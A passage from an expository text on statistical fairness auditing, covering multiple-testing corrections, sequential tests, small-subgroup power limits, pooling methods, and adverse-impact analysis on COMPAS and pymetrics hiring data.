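Cherian and Candès use the simultaneous limits to certify groups, that is, to declare that the system serves them adequately. Flagging a group means declaring that its gap exceeds a tolerance. They control the familywise error rate for certificates and only the false discovery rate for flags, because they consider a false certificate the worse mistake. People then have a reason to stop looking while the group keeps getting bad results, whereas after a false flag somebody reviews more cases and finds that the gap was smaller than it looked.

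To flag groups, the auditor uses the bootstrap to estimate each gap's standard error, then subtracts the tolerance from the gap and divides the result by the standard error. A gap of 12 points with a standard error of three and a tolerance of five exceeds the tolerance by 2.3 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.01. The auditor then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values for all groups. Cherian and Candès prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the target is known in advance and either the groups don't overlap or the metric is a yes-or-no outcome. They expect the result to hold more widely.

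In a test of the flags on Californian census data with 89 groups, the false discovery rate never exceeded 4.5%, against a target of 10%, even with 100 cases. This result doesn't show how many real gaps the method would find, because a procedure that flags almost nothing also has a low false discovery rate.

Whether a false flag is worse than a missed violation depends on what follows a flag. If a regulator fines a company or orders it to withdraw a product, a false flag is expensive. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore splits the search for harmful gaps into two tasks. The first, "violation certification", is a formal finding against the system (the opposite of what Cherian and Candès mean by "certify"), and it keeps false accusations to a fixed rate. The auditor computes a lower confidence limit for the gap. A limit above the tolerance establishes a violation,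 while a limit between zero and the tolerance establishes that there is a gap but not that it is unacceptable. The second task, "sensitivity screening", is for early warnings. It misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance.

A small group can easily end up with neither a certificate nor a flag, and an audit should list such groups as unresolved.

### The COMPAS data again

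Cherian and Candès demonstrated both methods on 6,781 defendants from ProPublica's 2016 COMPAS data. The dataset is old, but the example shows what searching many groups adds to comparing Black and white defendants.

They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the average, with a false discovery rate of 10%. The method flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25. It traced the disparity among Black defendants mainly to the younger ones, which ProPublica's comparison by race alone could not have revealed. The flags don't identify the cause of the gap. By Chouldechova's formula, a higher rearrest rate among young people could be enough to produce it.

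Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, had argued that positive predictive value was the right measure of fairness, so Cherian and Candès tested the claim that this value was no lower for Black defendants than for white ones. Among 2,525 Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores, they found that it was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. That figure is a one-sided 90% limit for a single comparison, so it needed no correction for multiple comparisons and does not apply to the smaller subgroups. It also depends considerably on the chosen confidence level. With ProPublica's published counts, which cover slightly more people, the same kind of limit is about 1.3 points, and a two-sided 95% interval runs from about 0 to 7.7. Any errors in ProPublica's rearrest records would affect both calculations.

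The subgroup analysis of predictive value produced simultaneous 90% intervals for 58 combinations of race, sex and age. The intervals supported Northpointe's claim for several Black subgroups but not all. A separate flagging audit found three groups whose predictive value was more than five points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three results may reflect a single problem.

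Cherian and Candès report 48 subgroups in the text on their false positive audit but 58 in the caption of the figure showing the flags, and they don't explain the difference. It could affect borderline flags, because each Benjamini–Hochberg limit is about 21% higher with 48 tests than with 58.

An auditor can also let software look for the worst-affected group. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, developed a scan that finds the subgroup with the most significant bias, and used it to detect further intersectional biases in COMPAS. The number of comparisons is then the number of subgroups the search could have picked, even though it reports only one. As a simple safeguard for very large searches, Cherian and Candès suggest finding candidate groups in one half of the data and testing only those groups in the other half.

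### The case against correction

Some epidemiologists reject corrections altogether. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, objects that reducing false positives makes real associations easier to miss. He also rejects chance as the default explanation for what researchers observe, since science assumes that nature follows regular laws. In an audit, the equivalent argument is that systems trained on unequal data will probably treat groups unequally, so the auditor shouldn't start by assuming that every gap is due to chance.

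Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that a correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. In an audit, a company that does not want to find a gap could add metrics and groups that nobody cares about until the Bonferroni threshold is too strict to meet. Perneger recommends simply describing which tests were done and why. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, go further and argue that researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests at all.

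*Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem* (Frane, 2020) answers Rothman and Perneger point by point. Bonferroni and similar methods don't require anyone to believe that all gaps are zero. Even if only two of the gaps are truly zero, testing both without correction can nearly double the familywise error rate. Switching from p-values to confidence intervals doesn't avoid the problem, because a reader who picks the most striking of 40 intervals is likely to pick one that is wrong. Frane agrees with Perneger that deciding which tests belong together is partly subjective, but argues that choosing a sample size or a 5% error rate is too, and that researchers can still make such choices on principle.

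Frane argues that researchers can find more real effects by collecting a larger sample, rather than by tolerating more false positives. This reply on missed findings is weaker for audits, because an auditor often can't collect a larger sample. If a county has scored 30 Native American defendants, there are no others to add.

Correcting for multiple tests raises the gap needed for significance most in small groups like that. Suppose the auditor compares each group's error rate with a fixed standard of 10%. For a group of 50 people, a single test at the 5% level requires a gap of 8.3 points, and a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises this to 12.8. For a group of 2,000, the correction raises it from 1.3 points to 2.0. Whatever the group's size, a gap that a single test would detect 80% of the time is detected only about 41% of the time after the correction. The worry that correction hides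 harm to small groups is therefore justified whenever people read "not significant" as "no gap".

Frane would blame this reading rather than the correction, and he is right about the logic. But auditors know that readers make this mistake, so they should at least publish the uncorrected interval next to the corrected result. If auditors require a certificate for each group, instead of clearing every group without a flag, the correction makes it harder to declare a small group well served, which gives the company a reason to collect more data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) pursues a similar aim with fairness metrics built on hypothesis tests, and reports that these metrics encourage developers to gather data.

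Gelman and colleagues reject the terms of the dispute. They doubt that any true difference is exactly zero, so they don't much care about false positives in the usual sense. They care about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. Their remedy is a multilevel model, which treats the groups' true rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each measured rate towards the overall average. In the simplest model, the group's own measurement gets the weight

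σ²/(σ² + SE²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups and SE is the standard error of the group's rate. The overall average gets the rest. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, σ is four points, and a small group has a measured rate of 20% with a standard error of five points. Its own result gets a weight of 0.39, and the estimate becomes 13.9%. If the standard error were one point, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate 19.4%. This partial pooling, as Gelman and colleagues call it, moves the estimates where Bonferroni would leave them in place and widen their intervals.

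They compared partial pooling with uncorrected tests in simulations based on coaching for an American school exam, with eight schools and 28 possible pairs. When the true effects differed little, 7% of the uncorrected comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction, not much better than guessing. With partial pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. For mathematics scores in American states, which differ a lot, partial pooling allowed more comparisons to be made with confidence than a false discovery rate correction did.

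Those simulations drew the true effects from the kind of distribution the model assumes, which favours it. The assumption is riskier in an audit. A speech system might fail one small group because its accent was missing from the training data, and the model would pull that group's bad result towards the average of groups without the problem. If the small group's true error rate in the example were 20%, the estimate would still average 13.9%. Pooling can therefore hide harm as effectively as Bonferroni can. Pooling works best when the auditor has no reason to think any group is special, or can include the reason (such as the amount of training data per accent) in the model.

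Gelman and colleagues also concede that a classical correction is reasonable where true differences are close to zero. Their example is a study in which very attractive parents had more daughters. They counted 20 comparisons that its author could plausibly have made, and the finding would not have been statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Wang's compromise is sensible for most audits. Auditors choose in advance a small set of comparisons that could lead to action, correct those for multiple testing, and treat the rest as leads that need more evidence. Auditors face the same choice when a hiring audit covers many job positions.

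### Repeated audits of a running system

Repeating an audit also adds comparisons. An auditor who tests each month's new data at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system is fair throughout. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, this chance grows more slowly because the tests share data. It still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced tests, and an auditor who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

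Splitting the 5% across the tests keeps the total chance of a false positive within 5%. One scheme allows 2.5% for the first test and halves the limit for each test after that. By the twelfth month the limit is about 0.001%, so the audit can hardly detect a problem that begins late in the year.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks, a property that statisticians call anytime-valid. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. Each round uses one new result from each group. If A and B are the two results, scored 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the auditor multiplies the current wealth by

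1 + λ(A − B)

The bet λ can be positive or negative, and the auditor must fix it before seeing the round's results. With λ = 0.4, an error for group A alone multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and an error for group B alone multiplies it by 0.6. Otherwise, the wealth stays the same.

If the groups have equal error rates, gains and losses balance on average under any betting strategy. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round, declare a gap as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and stop or continue for any reason. If the true error rates are 20% and 10%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 150 rounds with a constant bet of 0.4. An auditor doesn't know the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with a bet of zero and adjusts it based on earlier rounds, which takes longer.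 Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

They compared this with repeated permutation tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected permutation tests occasionally found the gap sooner, but their false alarm rate was around 50%. The betting test stayed within its false alarm limit and was almost always faster than permutation tests with the halving scheme. It also worked when a fair model was replaced by an unfair one after 400 rounds, although it may miss a gap that appears briefly and then closes.

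With more than two groups, the auditor runs several bets at once and raises the threshold each stake must reach. For ten groups, the auditor places nine bets, one on each pair of adjacent groups in a list, and the threshold rises from 20 to 180. To ignore gaps below a tolerance, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from the difference in each round and places one bet in each direction, with a threshold of 40.

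If the budget runs out before the wealth reaches 20, the auditor may draw a random number and declare a gap with a probability that depends on the wealth (40% at a wealth of 8). This optional step is statistically valid and can be used only once, but it would be hard to defend in public, and few companies would accept a finding that depended on a random draw.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of subgroup monitoring for clinical risk models, uses an older method called CUSUM, which adds up departures from the expected gap and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The auditor sets that limit by choosing the average time between false alarms. This suits a hospital that expects to monitor a model for years and can investigate an occasional false alarm. *KAISEN* describes its monitoring as an initial probe, well short of a validated clinical tool.

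No sequential method can detect a gap in error rates before the true outcomes arrive. If a score predicts rearrest within two years, the auditor must wait two years to learn which low scores were correct, so even the fastest test would use decisions made two years earlier.

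## Subgroups too small to judge

Correcting for many tests makes small groups harder to judge, but many subgroups are too small even for a single test. An auditor can check this in advance by calculating the minimum detectable gap, which is the smallest true gap that a test on a given number of people would find with a chosen power, usually 80%. Power is the probability that the test finds a gap of a stated size when that gap exists.

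### How many people an audit needs

A test at the 5% level declares a gap when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that size, the measured gap falls on either side of the line equally often, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable gap is therefore 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the standard error for two rates, p₁ and p₂, and solving for the number of people in each group gives

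n = 2.80² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

To tell an error rate of 15% from one of 10%, the auditor needs

n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.09)/0.05² ≈ 680

people in each group. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons raises 1.96 to 3.02, and n rises to about 1,300. If the comparison group is very large, its sampling error hardly matters, but the small group still needs about 400 people for a single test.

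These numbers include only the people in the metric's denominator. If the metric is the false negative rate for a disease that 5% of people have, finding 680 patients with the disease requires screening about 13,700 people in each group.

The table shows the minimum detectable gap for two groups of equal size when the better-served group has an error rate of 10%. The figures for 50 people are rough because the normal approximation is poor at that size.

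| People in each group | One test | 20 tests, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 points | 32 points |
| 100 | 15 points | 21 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 6 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 4 points |

Suppose the true error rates are 12% and 9%, as in the earlier example. With 2,000 people per group, an audit has an 87% chance of finding the gap. With 200 per group, the chance is about 17%, and the measured gap has to reach six points to be significant. Any audit of that size that finds the gap will therefore report it as at least twice its true size.

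### How quickly groups shrink

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 5,000 American hospital patients with diabetes. The sample included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, and only six of the women over 80 were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, age band and sex produced 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25.

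Even a large sample can include too few people from a narrow subgroup. According to Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) in *Model-based metrics*, about 1.3% of Americans are non-Hispanic Black men aged 39 to 52. A random sample of the country would need about 52,000 people to include 680 of these men. If the metric counts only those with a condition that 5% of them have, the sample would need about a million people.

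Each added attribute also multiplies the number of groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* counts 2,592 subgroups for a European audit that combines three yes-or-no attributes with three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, leaving out age. Even if all the groups were the same size, including 680 people from each would require a sample of nearly 1.8 million.

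### Showing that a gap is small

An audit with little statistical power is likely to give a non-significant result whether or not there is a gap. In the diabetes sample, Herlihy and colleagues tested whether a model's false negative rate varied with race, age and sex. They got a p-value of 0.47, and the confidence intervals for most groups were wide. They rightly concluded that the sample was too small to settle the question and gave no definitive evidence of equal performance.

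An auditor who wants to claim that there is no important gap can use an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true gap is at least that large in either direction. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction, and both results must be significant. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

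Suppose the margin is three percentage points. If one group of 200 people has 21 errors and another group of 200 has 20, the gap is half a point and its 90% interval runs from −4.5 to 5.5 points. If each group has 2,000 people, with 210 errors in one and 200 in the other, the gap is the same but the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points. Neither gap is statistically significant, but only the second audit supports the claim that any gap is smaller than three points.

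Equivalence tests need large groups too. If both true error rates are 10%, a test with a three-point margin needs about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing, and a test with a five-point margin needs about 620. With 40 people per group, even identical measured rates of 10% give an interval of ±11 points for the difference. The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise it is easy to choose one just wide enough to pass. The margin depends on how much harm an error does, so it can't be chosen on statistical grounds.

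If the only concern is whether one group is served worse, one of the two tests is enough. Cherian and Candès' certificates are also one-sided, since they require a group's lower limit to exceed a standard.

### Resolution limits

The "resolution limit" is Ferrara's term for the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. Some groups are so small that no result would be significant, however extreme, and he calls this range the "no-power zone". Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many unfavourable decisions it takes to establish that a system disadvantages a group. In the table, these decisions are refusals.

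| Refusal rate overall | Smallest significant result |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 refusals in a group of 10 |
| 40% | 8 refusals in a group of 10 |
| 50% | 9 refusals in a group of 10 |
| 90% | 35 refusals in a group of 35 |

The last row requires such a large group because, when a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group's refusal rate can be at most 10 percentage points higher. If the system treated a group of 20 like everyone else, it would still refuse all 20 about 12% of the time. For a group of 35, that probability falls to about 2.5%, the usual limit for one side of a two-sided test.

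These limits describe which observed results would count as significant, a less demanding standard than 80% power. Suppose a system refuses 30% of people overall, but its true refusal rate for one group is 60%. A sample of ten people from that group will include six or more refusals only 63% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the group's true rate would need to be about 67%, or 37 points above the overall rate.

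Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed tolerance of ten points on the COMPAS data. For one small group, the fixed tolerance indicated a violation in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while their test gave the same result every time. This is better than a result that depends on the split, but consistency is weak evidence in favor of a test in a small group, because a test with almost no power is also consistent when it almost never detects a violation.

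### A planted gap

A simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* shows how detection of performance gaps improves with group size. The researchers generated data in which a model's true positive rate was 85% for a very large reference group and 70% for several small groups, a real gap of 15 points. They tested six small groups of each size and repeated the simulation ten times.

| Positive cases in the group | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 120 |
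|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap detected | 9% | 23% | 27% | 52% | 58% | 85% | 95% |

A true positive rate includes only people who truly belong to the positive class. The simulated groups had about four times as many members as positive cases, so five cases in the table mean a group of about 20 people, and 120 cases mean about 480. The test used the model's training data, whereas an audit would use new cases, but the results agree well with the power formula. With such a large reference group, the formula gives 80% power at about 73 cases.

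In a related experiment, the test flagged 11% of groups that had the same gap but only about six positive cases each. It also flagged 7% of groups that had no gap, most of which were larger. A flag on a group with about six positive cases is therefore very weak evidence of a problem.

Developers who act on such flags may be correcting noise. When the researchers trained a model to shrink every measured gap, the average gap in the smallest groups fell by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data. Their own method, which penalises mainly the gaps that have statistical support, reduced it by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data. They acknowledge, however, that if a small group has a real gap that the test can't confirm, their method also holds back the correction for that gap.

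### Why summaries of disparity are too high

The upward bias that Lum and colleagues found in summaries such as the best-to-worst difference arises because an absolute difference can't be negative, so chance errors in either direction make it larger. In an ordinary gap, which can be positive or negative, errors in opposite directions cancel out over many audits.

The bias grows as groups get smaller or more numerous. If ten groups of 200 people all have a true error rate of 10%, the expected difference between the best and worst observed rates is 6.5 points. With ten groups of 100 it is about 9 points, and with 40 groups of 100 it is about 13. Even with two groups of 100, the expected absolute gap is 3.4 points.

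Lum and colleagues correct the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple formula. Let Yₖ be the measured rate in group k, μₖ the true rate and σₖ the standard error. For K groups with an average measured rate of Ȳ, the measured variance is

V = (ΣYₖ² − KȲ²)/(K − 1)

Sampling error affects both terms:

1. On average, Yₖ² equals μₖ² + σₖ², so the first term is too large by Σσₖ².
2. The average Ȳ has a variance of Σσₖ²/K², so KȲ² is too large by Σσₖ²/K.
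3. The numerator is therefore too large by Σσₖ² × (K − 1)/K.
4. Dividing by K − 1 leaves an excess of Σσₖ²/K, the average squared standard error.

The corrected estimate is V minus that excess, or zero if the result is negative. In the example, each standard error is 3 points, so the excess is 9. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, V is 25 and the corrected variance is 16, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is 4 points. If V is 9, the corrected variance is zero, and chance alone can explain the spread.

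Bootstrapping this estimate calls for a second correction, because resampling adds another round of error. The variance of each resampled rate is

2μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ − μₖ(1 − μₖ)/nₖ²

or almost twice the original. Subtracting the excess only once would leave ten equal groups with an apparent standard deviation of about 3 points. In simulations by Lum and colleagues with groups that really differed, only 60% to 68% of the intervals with a single correction contained the true variance, against 93% to 95% with both.

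After the corrections, the American census data no longer gave firm evidence that true positive rates differed between eight age bands or between racial groups. The smallest band, people over 85, made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and only those with high incomes count towards its true positive rate. With groups that small, the corrected result can't show that the model performs equally well for everyone.

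### Collecting, merging and suppressing

Collecting more data is the only remedy that adds information about the group itself. Waiting for cases to accumulate is slow. If a system handles 10,000 people a year and a group makes up 1.3% of them, reaching 680 cases from that group takes more than five years, and the company may have replaced the system by then. Deliberately recruiting people from the group is faster, but the sample then no longer matches the population, so the auditor has to weight the results when calculating an overall average.

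Merging small groups increases the sample size, but it can hide the harm the auditor is looking for. Suppose a system makes 15 errors on 50 people from one group and 12 errors on 150 people from another. The merged error rate is 13.5%, with an interval of about 9% to 19%, so it is compatible with a standard of 10%. The first group alone has an error rate of 30%, and even with only 50 people its interval of 19% to 44% lies entirely above the standard. Merging makes more sense when the groups are likely to have similar results, such as people aged 60 to 64 and 65 to 69, than when the auditor puts everyone left over into an "other" category.

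Some auditors leave small groups out. This avoids false alarms, and it can be necessary where publishing a count of two or three would identify someone. But if Herlihy and colleagues had excluded groups of fewer than 25, they would have dropped nearly half of their 32 groups. If auditors instead list a small group with its size and the words "too few to judge", readers at least learn that nobody has established how well the system works for that group.

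### Borrowing strength from other groups

Partial pooling uses data from people outside a small group to improve the group's estimate, by pulling its measured rate towards the overall average. Herlihy and colleagues use a more detailed version, structured regression. They measure the metric in each group, then fit a regression to those measurements with terms for each race, age band and sex, a separate term for each of the 32 combinations, and a few clinical averages, such as the average number of previous hospital stays. The fit gives more weight to groups with more precise measurements.

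A penalty pulls every term towards zero unless the data support it. With no penalty, the regression reproduces each group's measured rate, and with a very strong one it gives every group the same average. Auditors choose a strength in between by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the regression on part of the data and checking it on the rest. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 then comes mainly from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

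To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated about 74,000 hospital admissions as the truth and drew samples of 5,000 from them. Structured regression was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Simple partial pooling did about as well, but the researchers know of no standard way to build confidence intervals for it. The intervals from structured regression had roughly the right coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more people, so a group of six would be measured as precisely as a group of nine.

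Structured regression, like simple partial pooling, can hide a harm that affects only one small group. Only the separate term for Hispanic women over 80 can capture a problem specific to them, and with six patients in the group, the penalty will usually shrink that term to nearly zero.

Miller and colleagues pool information at an earlier stage. Their method models the scores that a system gives to individuals, in these steps:

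1. Fit a statistical model that predicts a person's score from their true outcome, demographic group and other characteristics, using everyone in the audit.
2. Check it on data not used in the fit. If it describes a group's scores worse than a simple curve fitted to that group alone, revise it or return to the group's own results.
3. Simulate many scores for each group from the fitted model.
4. Calculate the false positive rate, AUROC or any similar metric from the simulated scores.

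In tests on simulated heart patients and real diabetes patients, the gains were largest in the smallest groups. But when the scores depended on combinations of attributes and the statistical model omitted them, its AUROC estimates were worse than estimates from each group's data alone. Miller and colleagues describe their intervals as slightly overconfident. Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on diabetes records from the same source and found that the intervals' coverage was well below the stated level.

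Both kinds of pooling make it harder to put an interval around a gap. The estimates for two groups share much of the same data, so their errors are correlated, and the auditor can't combine their standard errors as if the estimates were independent. Pooling also tends to pull the two estimates towards each other, which makes the gap look smaller, so a small pooled gap is poor grounds for clearing a system. Pooling is best used to decide which groups to investigate first, with the raw counts published alongside.

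### The same standard for every group

One way to handle small groups is to allow larger gaps for them. Kearns and colleagues proposed a metric that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data and compares the result with a fixed limit. *The Intersectionality Problem* objects that this lowers the standard of fairness for small groups, which often include those with a history of discrimination. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points passes.

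This objection rests on a principle the paper calls minimal justice, that the standard should be no lower for disadvantaged groups than for anyone else. The paper also requires that a metric apply one idea of fairness consistently, with no exemption for small numbers of people, and that it not reward developers for avoiding data. The weighted metric does reward them for avoiding data. If a model is right 85% of the time overall but 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007 and the model passes. If the developer then gathers more data and the group's share doubles, the weighted gap becomes 0.014 and the same model fails.

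The paper proposes asking whether the system is good enough for every group, instead of whether it is equally good for all of them. It offers two versions of this test, with opposite burdens of proof. The optimist presumes that the system meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and reports the lowest upper confidence limit among the groups. The pessimist presumes that it falls short until the data show otherwise, and reports the lowest lower limit.

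Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 1,000 people from one group and 80% accurate on 20 people from another. The table shows both metrics for this case and for one in which the auditor finds 500 people from the second group and the model is still 80% accurate on them.

| People in the second group | Optimist's metric | Pessimist's metric |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91.6% | 65.3% |
| 500 | 82.9% | 77.1% |

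With 20 people, the second group's poor result has no effect on the optimist's metric, because that group's upper limit is higher than the first group's. Collecting more data lowers the optimist's score and raises the pessimist's, so a company judged by the optimist's metric has a reason not to collect more. The paper recognises this risk. In its experiments on benchmark datasets, both metrics tended to rise with more data, but the researchers also retrained the models on the extra data, which made them more accurate. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if an auditor gathered more data on a finished system.

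An ordinary significance test puts the burden of proof where the optimist does. The stated standard is the same for every group, but a small group must suffer a much larger gap before anyone has to respond. The minimal justice objection therefore applies in practice to any audit that treats "not significant" as a pass, even though the paper presents both of its metrics as satisfying the principle.

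The pessimist's version is the better choice for high-stakes decisions, although the paper's formula needs correcting. It uses the normal approximation, so if a model is right about all five members of a group, the lower limit is 100%. A one-sided Wilson limit would be 65%. Even the Wilson limit can't exceed 88% for a group of 20, so no model could demonstrate 90% accuracy for a group that small. With 2,592 subgroups, almost every system would fail to demonstrate high accuracy for all of them. A regulator could reasonably accept that as an accurate summary of the evidence, but would still need another basis for deciding whether to allow the system.

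*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting the minimum detectable gap. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group that is too small to judge, the auditor should then examine how the system makes decisions, which features it uses, how group membership could influence them, and what is documented about past practice. For example, if an auditor finds that a hiring system rejects applicants with a gap in employment, they can ask how that rule affects disabled women over 50, even if only six of them have applied.

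## Hiring audits: the four-fifths rule, significance tests and the unit of analysis

Hiring is one of the few fields in which a government has set a numerical benchmark for gaps between groups. The US benchmark comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for a racial, ethnic or sex group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The group's rate divided by the highest rate is called the impact ratio, so the four-fifths rule sets the benchmark at 0.8. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it for the job or meets certain other conditions.

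### Two tests that can disagree

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap but ignores the number of applicants, so auditors add a significance test. The usual choice is the pooled z-test. Let s₁ be the highest group's selection rate and n₁ its number of applicants, with s₂ and n₂ for the group of interest. The auditor first calculates the selection rate for both groups combined:

p = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂)/(n₁ + n₂)

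and then the test statistic:

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The formula uses the combined rate because the test assumes that the two true rates are equal. A gap is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. The table shows three invented audits.

| Applicants | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 70% and 50% | 0.71 | 1.07 | Yes | No |
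| 100,000 and 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 0.98 | 4.47 | No | Yes |
| 500 and 500 | 58% and 46% | 0.79 | 3.80 | Yes | Yes |

In the first audit, selecting one more person from the group of ten would raise the ratio to 0.86. In the second, the gap is almost certainly real but only one percentage point.

The third audit meets both conditions because the z-test rules out a ratio of 1 and the measured ratio falls just under 0.8. It doesn't establish that the true ratio is below that, since the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.89.

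The number of applicants needed to detect a gap depends heavily on how selective the job is. If the true ratio is 0.8 and the higher selection rate is 58%, the z-test needs about 290 people per group for 80% power. If the higher rate is 5%, it needs about 6,700. At either sample size, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 only about half the time.

Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", but the provision sets no threshold for practical significance. Many auditors simplify this by finding adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and a z-test is significant.

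### The pymetrics data

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone else, so the paper treats a missing recommendation as a rejection.

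Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, and the company's own researchers had reached a similar result. But with about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and 640,000 from white applicants, z is about 41, so the pooled gap is certainly not due to chance.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the pooled ratio is the wrong measure, or at least incomplete, because the guidelines concern selection for a particular job. They tested each position separately, comparing every racial group with the group that had the highest selection rate. They counted adverse impact when the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

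| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but that figure is the share of applications. It also says the system "discriminated" in these positions. The paper's wording is more careful, and it notes that evidence of adverse impact does not necessarily make an employer's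 conduct illegal.

pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before use. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them to avoid adverse impact during training. The later results show why an auditor also needs data from deployment, when the applicants may differ from the people on whom the company tested the model.

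### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling positions can hide gaps. If a system favours one group for warehouse jobs and another for finance jobs, the two gaps can cancel out. A large position without a gap can also dilute the gaps in several small ones.

Pooling can even hide a gap that disadvantages the same group in every position. In this invented example, Black applicants mostly apply for the job that accepts more people.

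| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 320 of 400 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 240 of 600 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.96 |

Something like this probably happened in the pymetrics data. In the 82 positions, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations if they had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group. The average gap between the two rates was 29 percentage points. Across all 1,746 positions, the pooled gap of 5.8 points implies a shortfall of only about 9,000. The two figures use different comparison groups, which explains part of the difference. But Black applicants may also have done relatively well in other positions, or applied more often to positions where most applicants were recommended.

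Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions into broad occupations, the average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematics, the average for Black applicants was 0.81, yet 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction.

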